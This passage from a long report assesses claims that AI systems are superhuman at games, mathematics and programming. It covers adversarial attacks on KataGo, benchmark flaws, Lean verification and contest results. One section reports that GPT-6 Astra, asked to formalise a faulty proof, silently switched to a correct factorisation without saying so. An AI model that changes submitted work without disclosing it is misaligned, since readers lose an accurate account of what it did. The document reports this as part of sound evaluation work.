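Comparison with Deep Blue also shows that most of the improvement in chess engines since then has come from choosing better lines to examine and judging the resulting positions more accurately. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists an older Stockfish as evaluating 127,000 positions a second on a 500-megahertz Pentium III from 1999, a faster chip than Carlini's Pentium Pro. Deep Blue evaluated more than 1,500 times as many, yet Hackaday puts its rating at 2,700, well below Stockfish's on the Pentium Pro.

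The effects of better software and faster hardware can only partly be separated. Stockfish judges positions with a neural network that its developers trained on modern computers, so the program could not have been produced with the computers of 1997, even though they could have run it. The old machine's superiority over Kasparov is also an estimate, based on comparing ratings from different pools of players. Tom's Hardware estimates that it would have beaten him nine times out of ten, while Hackaday more cautiously expects that it would have won at least a few games.

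### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go took longer because the board is larger, there are many more possible moves, and it is hard to write down rules for judging who is ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined neural networks that judged positions with a search through possible continuations. DeepMind trained the networks first on human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, four games to one.

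AlphaGo beat Lee much more clearly than Deep Blue had won its match, but they played only five games. If the two sides had been equal, AlphaGo would have won at least four of the five about 19 per cent of the time. Lee was also no longer the top-ranked player. Better evidence came in 2017, when an improved version won 60 fast online games in a row against leading professionals, then beat Ke Jie, the world number one, three games to nil. A player who wins 60 out of 60 very probably has a true winning rate of at least 95 per cent, equivalent to a lead of more than 500 Elo points. Fast games favour computers, but the three games against Ke were slower.

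AlphaZero followed in December 2017. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and learned each game by playing itself. In chess it played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Critics objected that Stockfish was handicapped by a fixed minute for every move, little memory for storing positions and no library of openings. DeepMind responded with a longer test, published in 2018, in which each side managed its own time. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839, a lead of about 50 points.

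Neither test included a person. AlphaZero is considered superhuman at chess because it beat Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human. This inference assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. The assumption works well for ordinary play but can fail badly when a player sets out to exploit one particular opponent.

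### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned by methods similar to AlphaZero's and is considerably stronger than top professionals in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed while the attacker played it repeatedly. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

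The first successful attack exploited the computer scoring rules in use by getting KataGo to pass before it had secured its territory, which lost it the game. Go players reasonably objected that people would have scored many of these games as wins for KataGo. A later attack did not depend on the scoring rules. The attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late to save, and lost every stone in it. This attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and it still worked when KataGo searched much further ahead.

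People could use the technique too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and co-author of the study, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), each time training a new attacker against the improved program:

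| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the surrounded ring, even though the programs had been trained very differently. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the programs used different amounts of search.

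Pelrine's wins refute the claim that KataGo is superhuman only if the claim covers every human using any legal strategy. He could beat it almost at will, but a professional who tries to play normal Go well will still lose to it.

Human players also have weaknesses that opponents prepare for, but a professional who lost a game this way would look out for the trick in the next one, whereas a fixed program keeps losing to it. A better defense of KataGo is that the attackers used millions of practice games, and no human champion could face such preparation. That defense applies to how the weakness was discovered, and it matters less once a person can learn the method and repeat it.

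The result also shows a limit of Elo ratings. The first attacker beat KataGo but lost to amateurs, who would themselves lose to KataGo. Elo gives each player a single number, so it can't represent a circle of wins like this one. Testers who want to make claims about worst-case play therefore need to have someone search for weaknesses, as well as collect a rating from ordinary games.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

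Video games introduced hidden information and continuous action. They also raised a new problem of fairness, because a computer can act faster and more precisely than a person using a mouse. The games have so many characters, maps and items that AI developers often simplified them before their systems played.

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls a character called a hero. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil. The match was limited to 17 of the 117 heroes then available and excluded several items that let a player control extra units. OpenAI's programmers had written rules by hand for some decisions, such as which items to buy. The system read the state of the game as data instead of looking at a screen.

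OpenAI then opened the system to the public for a few days. It won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games, although 29 teams beat it at least once. OpenAI Five was therefore clearly stronger than nearly everyone at this version of Dota 2. OG's skill at choosing among 117 heroes and countering the other team's choices mattered much less than usual, so the match is weak evidence of who would have won the full game.

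DeepMind's AlphaStar first played professionals at StarCraft II, a game of building and commanding an army, in December 2018 and won all ten games against two players. Every game used the same map, and both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races. AlphaStar could see everything visible to its units across the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera to see different areas. In short bursts, it also issued commands faster than its opponents could. In January 2019, a version that had to use the camera lost a live game to one of the same players.

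DeepMind removed most of these advantages for a second test later in 2019. AlphaStar played anonymously on the public European server, viewed the game through a camera, had a limit on its rate of actions and played all three races, with a separate network for each. It ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. This result is impressive but not superhuman in the strict sense, because the strongest professionals could still rank above AlphaStar.

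### Language models at the chessboard

Published chess ratings for general-purpose models differ widely. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports results from Kaggle Game Arena, a platform on which models play one another. *ChessBench* (2026) is a commentary, signed "Claude.ai", on a benchmark of the same name. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, rated several leading models for comparison with one of their own. Together with *LLM CHESS*, these sources give two models two very different ratings each:

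| Model | Source | Rating | Opponents, scale and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | *LLM CHESS* | 758 | An engine of adjustable strength, on a chess.com scale; legal moves listed on request |
| o3 | Chessdom | 1,686 | Other language models, with an estimated human equivalent; text only, no tools |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *ChessBench* | 1,149 | The benchmark's own scale; illegal moves forfeit games |
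| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | Bhaskar and colleagues | 2,201 | Eight engines, on the scale of the website Lichess |

Magnus Carlsen's estimate of about 1,200 for o3 in the Kaggle tournament falls between its two ratings.

Differences between rating pools explain part of the disagreement. *LLM CHESS* used the engine Dragon 1, whose weakest setting has an estimated chess.com rating of 250, with another 125 points for each level above it. The Kaggle organisers had the models play one another at least 40 times per pairing and then estimated human-equivalent ratings from the results. Lichess ratings run high. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2,730 there, although the title requires an official rating of only 2,500. That suggests an offset of perhaps 200 points at the top, which is far too small to explain the gap of more than 1,000 between the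 two Gemini ratings.

Rules about illegal moves also matter. *LLM CHESS* allowed three attempts at a valid action per conversational turn and ten turns per move, after which the model lost. Kaggle did not check moves for the models before they played them. o3 scored lower under the more forgiving rule, which makes its ratings more puzzling. Its reasoning effort is a more likely explanation. *LLM CHESS* tested o3 at its low setting against the engine, and found that models generally did better against a weak opponent when they reasoned for longer.

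The prompt can also change the task. *LLM CHESS* showed models the current position on request but no record of earlier moves, so they had to make a new plan every turn. The *ChessBench* commentary reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8 to 73 per cent. Some apparently bad chess therefore comes from difficulty working out which moves are legal.

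The commentary's own figures don't support its further claim that this difficulty explains the models' low ratings. *ChessBench* multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal move, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.81, so at most 19 per cent of its games contained an illegal move. If the model forfeited all of those games and still scored half the available points against opponents rated 1,149, it must have scored about 62 per cent in the remaining games, which corresponds to a rating only 83 points higher. The forfeits therefore can't have lowered its rating much, though losing track of the pieces may also cause bad legal moves.

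Older models did worse. In *LLM CHESS*, 44 models played 30 games each against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Models trained to reason at length before answering won 45 per cent of their games on average, and the others won less than 1 per cent. Only o3 at medium effort won every game. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games and found none that could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players. Their paper appeared in July 2026, but such results go out of date quickly. A rating of 2,201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro would put it far above Maia-1100.

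It would still be far weaker than the best humans. A player rated 2,201 can expect to score less than one point in every 20 games against the median grandmaster on Lichess.

Game Arena has since added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk to one another to work out who is secretly on the opposing team. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in both chess and Werewolf. These rankings compare the models only with each other, so first place doesn't show whether a model plays better than a human beginner.

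### A language model with a chess network inside

In October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Queen, a language model that plays chess and explains its moves. Its rating of 2,697 is close to the median grandmaster's and about 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Queen has four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), very few by current standards.

Much of that strength comes from a second network. Bhaskar and colleagues connected SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, to a chess network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. The chess network processes the position, and connecting layers pass its internal representation of the board to the language model, which writes an explanation and recommends a move. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the chess network's rating as 2,987,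 so the combined system plays worse than the chess network alone.

Queen first learned to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a given line, and then about the board after several more moves. Next it trained on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised its rating to 1,782. In each of seven later rounds, Queen analysed the positions that would follow its three most promising moves, another language model combined the analyses into a single explanation, and Queen trained on the results. Stockfish filtered out bad examples along the way. These seven rounds added 915 points to Queen's rating.

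Bhaskar and colleagues removed the chess network only from the early version of Queen, which was rated 1,782 with the network and 514 without it. Novaknown concludes that removing the network lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, but it subtracts 514 from 2,697, a rating from a later stage of training. Keeping the network but skipping the lessons about the board also produced a rating of 514, which shows that the language model couldn't use the network until it had learned to interpret it.

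Bhaskar and colleagues assign the figure of 514 to a model that loses all 32 of its test games, so it isn't a real measurement of strength either. The usual method can't produce a rating for such a player, because every possible rating predicts a score above zero. The games show only that the model was much weaker than its opponents, the weakest of which was rated 1,978.

Queen's own rating is uncertain too. It played four games against each of eight engine settings, and the method in *LLM CHESS* gives a 95 per cent margin of about 160 points either way. That range runs from just below the median International Master, at 2,560, to well above the median grandmaster. Turning a single loss into a win would raise the rating by about 40 points. None of the opponents was human, and Bhaskar and colleagues placed the results on the Lichess scale using the known strength of other Leela networks.

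On a separate test of 1,000 chess puzzles, Queen's first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Queen also chose a different move from its chess network in 54 per cent of positions that offered at least five good moves, so it does more than copy the network's preferred move and add an explanation. But its developers built and trained it for chess, so it is a narrow system that can also use language. Gemini's lower rating is better evidence of how well a general-purpose model plays.

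## Measuring mathematical ability

Testers judge a system's mathematical ability by the problems it can solve, because mathematics, unlike chess or Go, has no opponent to beat. The easiest tests use contest questions with known solutions, harder ones use research-level problems with a single correct answer, and the hardest use problems that nobody has solved.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

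Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. Contestants have to write full proofs, and officials called coordinators agree the marks with each country's team leaders.

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two narrow systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Together they solved four of the six and scored 28, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who both have long Olympiad experience, marked the proofs. AlphaProof had learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so it could get reliable feedback without human teachers. But people had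 to translate the contest problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, so it would have scored less under the contestants' time limit.

A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the time limit. Each solved five problems and scored 35, exactly the mark needed for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs and confirmed the score. OpenAI reported its own score, based on marking by three former medallists, and the organisers did not confirm it. Both models were still behind the best teenagers. Roughly one contestant in nine won gold that year, and five scored 42.

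*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* reports a perfect score of 42 for 2026. This too is only a company's claim unless the coordinators marked the proofs. A company that arranges its own marking can also choose which of several runs to announce.

Even a confirmed 42 can't show a margin over the best contestants, because it is the maximum score, just as a chess model that lost all 32 test games couldn't be given a rating. Six problems are also a small sample. A system with a 61 per cent chance of solving each problem would solve all six about one time in twenty, so a perfect paper rules out only success rates below 61 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The contestants are still at school, so a tie with the best of them is weak evidence of how a system compares with professional mathematicians.

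### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of several hundred much harder problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The hardest problems can take a specialist several days.

A program marks the answers in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or an exact expression. The model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and then submits a short function that returns its answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

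This makes marking quick and consistent, but the model doesn't have to prove its answer. Suppose a problem asks for the thousandth term of a sequence. A model could compute the first 20 terms, find a formula that fits them and use it to get the thousandth. It would earn the point if the formula happened to be correct, whereas an Olympiad marker would give little or no credit for an unproved formula.

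When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch has published two of the current 43 problems and tests models on the other 41, so Astra must have got 40 right. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them.

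The two percentages come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, so 19 of the original 50 had been faulty. If every fault had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a flawless solver would have scored 62 per cent on the old version of Tier 4.

The correction can't account for most of the rise, though. A score of 5 per cent on the original set is two or three problems. Even if the July 2025 model had also earned the point on all 12 corrected problems, it would have had at most 15 out of 43, or 35 per cent. Comparisons between models with similar scores are less reliable, because one point is about two percentage points, enough to reverse a close ranking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 a fault in the marking program had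 cost five model configurations a point for a problem they had solved. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, says that the June correction generally raised scores but barely changed the order of the models. It lists Claude Fable 5 as the leader at the time, with 88 per cent, about four problems behind Astra's later score.

Another reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the questions and solutions for part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems in the old version, and Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, including five that were held back. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, most of the problems the model solved should have been among those 28. Astra's score is even harder to explain this way, because Astra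 missed only one of 41 problems, and so at most one that OpenAI had never seen.

Every problem in Tier 4 has an author who knows how to solve it. A nearly perfect score therefore shows that one model can find the answers that specialists found in their own fields, but not that it can find anything they couldn't. Few if any mathematicians could match that score alone, since the problems cover most branches of mathematics.

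### How Lean checks a proof

Open problems have no answer key, and reading a long proof can take experts months. Researchers increasingly ask for formal proofs instead, usually in Lean. Here is one for a very small theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m : Nat, a = 2 * m)
    (hb : ∃ n : Nat, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k : Nat, a + b = 2 * k := by
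  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The proof works like this:

1. The first four lines state the theorem. They take two whole numbers, a and b, assume that a is twice some number and that b is twice some number, and claim that a + b is also twice some number.
2. The two lines that begin with "obtain" give names to those halves, so that a = 2m and b = 2n.
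3. The last line proposes m + n as half of a + b. It justifies this by replacing a with 2m and b with 2n, then using the rule that 2(m + n) = 2m + 2n.
4. Lean expands these instructions into a complete chain of elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every one. If the last line had proposed m + n + 1, Lean would have rejected the proof.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's basic assumptions, regardless of how long the proof is or whether a person or a language model wrote it. The kernel could contain a bug, but Epoch AI expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

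The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. If someone leaves out the last 2 in the theorem, it states only that a + b equals some number k. That is true of any two numbers, even or not, but Lean will still accept a proof of it under the name "even_add_even".

This happens in real research too, in subtler forms. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces have a sound mathematical basis. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the physicists who checked the claim, report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

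A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof published alongside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof.

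Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result of September 2026, a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five and proves its bound differently. The Lean theorem can still be right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen himself thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who want to learn from the paper have to check it separately.

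### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website that AI companies have used as an informal test, at first carelessly. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom had listed these problems as "open" because he didn't know of any solutions, but the model had found existing ones, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

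Real solutions followed in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had thought this number could grow only very slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as n to the power 1.014. Nine mathematicians checked the work and wrote a companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing open problems. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but that it didn't say how many other problems it had failed to solve at that price.

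In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test that provides the figure needed to calculate a success rate. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. It must produce a formal proof or disproof of the conjecture.

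The marking program, Comparator, is built to resist cheating. It keeps its own copy of each conjecture and rejects any proof that proves a different statement or changes a definition the conjecture depends on. It also rejects proofs with gaps or additional assumptions, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel, without relying on the model's own computer. A proof that passes can be trusted as long as the formal conjecture matches the original. Bloom reviewed the 18 formal conjectures that Epoch had an AI system translate, and the other 50 came from an existing public library.

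GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with more money, and it solved five in all:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
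| 74 | Infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have while avoiding a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the answer is no. For any fraction, however small, some set of n such numbers has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

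The score of two out of 68 is the right one for comparing models, because every model had the same budget and one attempt at each problem. The score of five is a better measure of what Astra can sometimes do, but reaching it cost more than $220,000 in computing. Another 56 problems remained unsolved after a total of 172 attempts, with two to five attempts at each.

Both scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because it had to write its proofs in Lean. A paper can cite a known theorem in one line, but if nobody has added it to Lean's library, the model has to prove it from scratch. The original proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI.

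Other people and systems soon solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27 per cent. That is about 234 claimed complete solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems posed.

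About 42 per cent of the main results, or roughly 156, came with a Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Mathematicians quickly found errors in the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects reactions from specialists. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions will contain errors, possibly serious. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of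 the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

Three withdrawals out of 722 isn't a high rate, but it includes only the errors found in the first day. Human papers contain mistakes too. When the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof tens of thousands of pages long, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, which describes that work, also reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. If formalisation keeps getting faster, machines may be able to check the remaining manuscripts, leaving people to check the statements.

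OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the experts examining it include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, and that they have stressed that their involvement doesn't certify the result. Another is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, which concerns how much space a needle needs to point in every direction.

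The Yang–Mills proof has gone furthest through outside review, but it is still in dispute. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues said they were satisfied that the proof established existence, but did not fully understand the 1,147-page written version. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that OpenAI presented the result as part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million reward. The official description of the problem specifically excludes the weak form of existence that the post says OpenAI proved, unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. The two judgments are compatible, because the reviewers were assessing whether the theorem was about Yang–Mills theory, and the post whether it met the terms of the prize.

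### When few people have tried

An AI system that solves an open problem has done something no human had done, but the problem may have stayed open only because hardly anyone had worked on it. Suppose each serious attempt by an expert has a 10 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. The problem would still be open 73 per cent of the time after three attempts, but only about 0.5 per cent of the time after 50.

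Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved first had been neglected. Adamczewski and Bloom describe them as obscure, forgotten until the website popularised them, and solvable by simple changes to well-known methods. Mathematicians may never have attempted some of the questions answered in OpenAI's October release. Infobae quoted several mathematicians who found these questions so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had posed them itself.

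A problem can be famous without many people having tried to solve it. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

Solving a neglected problem therefore doesn't count as superhuman in the strict sense. The new knowledge may be valuable, but it is poor evidence that the best mathematicians couldn't have done the same. Showing that requires a record of serious failed attempts by people with the right skills. The unit distance conjecture has such a record. Specialists had published numerous papers and partial results on it since 1946, but even the best had failed to resolve it before an AI system did.

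The newsletter Not Boring reports a much stronger case. According to its *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and an unreleased version of Claude produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified both the statement and the proof. Mathematicians have tried to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so lack of effort wouldn't explain why people hadn't already proved it. A single newsletter isn't enough to establish a claim this large, and the proof would be the joint work of a person and a model.

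Even a long list of such successes would not show that a system is better than every mathematician at mathematics in general. People score zero on a set of open problems because the testers left out everything that people had already solved, so a model cannot score lower than they do. The First Proof project has the opposite bias, because its problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but not yet published the solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. People were still ahead on the other three. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that in the first round, all the models together had solved perhaps eight of ten problems but had also produced thousands of pages of "garbage", according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell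 their own future*.

The case for calling these systems superhuman is stronger for speed. Erdős published about 1,500 papers in roughly six decades, or about two a month. If OpenAI's description of the roughly 156 results with Lean proofs is accurate, its model has solved open problems faster than any individual ever has, and in more fields. But this compares one person with a model that OpenAI can run in as many copies as the company will pay for, so the claim should be stated with those conditions.

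None of these tests measures the ability to find a question worth asking. Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own research, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

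## Measuring programming ability

Programming is easy to score because testers can check a program by running it. But each test covers a different part of a programmer's work, and the case for calling AI superhuman is much stronger for some parts than for others. AI systems have now beaten the world's best human programmers in contests. Tests of bug fixing and longer projects lack a comparable human result, and studies of programmers at work mostly measure people working with AI.

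### Programming contests

Entrants in programming contests write programs to solve a few precisely stated problems, and the organisers run the programs on hidden test cases. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the best-known contest for university students. Three teammates share one computer for five hours, and a problem counts only if their program passes every test. The organisers break ties by total time, adding 20 minutes for each wrong submission on a problem the team eventually solved.

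At the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2025), said the system got 11 problems right on its first answer and the hardest on its ninth. The system combined GPT-5 with an experimental model, and OpenAI said it had trained neither specifically for the contest. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, enough for second place. Gemini missed two problems that university teams solved. Both systems solved Problem C, which none of the 139 teams did. It asks for the fastest way to fill a set of reservoirs through adjustable ducts.

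A lead of one problem in one contest is weak evidence of superiority, and medals are an even rougher measure. Ficek and colleagues note that the fourth-placed team won gold with nine problems. A copy of the scoreboard hosted by UT Austin (2025) shows that the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology also solved nine but took longer and came 13th, one place too low for any medal. A system that solves nine problems could therefore qualify for gold or for no medal, depending on its time.

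The two sides also had different resources. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that its system had the same problems, time limit and judge as the students. But a company can run many copies of a model at once, whereas the three students on a team share one keyboard. Commenters on a post by jonathanirvings (2025) on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, asked how many candidate solutions OpenAI's system had generated and what it meant that the company "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not validate the system that produced them.

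AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites about a dozen of the world's best players to annual finals in two divisions. The heuristic division sets one open-ended problem, such as planning efficient delivery routes, and ranks entrants by the quality of their solutions. In the 2025 final the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat a model from OpenAI, his former employer. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion. The model finished ahead of all the other finalists, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). Dębiak's score was 9.5 per cent higher, but the scale applies only to that one problem, so the percentage doesn't measure the difference in programming ability.

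A year later people lost both divisions by a wide margin. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system won the heuristic final even though the organisers chose a problem meant to suit people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. The system is unlikely to have won by tuning a program to the visible test cases, because the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) base the final ranking on inputs that entrants have not been scored on before.

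OpenAI's system then won the algorithm division, in which each problem has an exact answer. It solved all five problems in the seven-hour contest, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The points for each problem, listed in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), imply that the runner-up solved Problems A, B and D. Even within one contest, the problems that are hard for people can differ from those that are hard for machines. The system quickly solved C, which was worth 1,500 points and which no human solved, then took about three hours over D, which was worth 2,500.

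These are the strongest results for AI in programming, because the opponents were among the best in the world. The system had no internet access, and its model was comparable to the general-purpose GPT-5.6. But OpenAI sponsored the event, the harness let the system use extra computing power, and each division held only one contest.

### How a contest system works

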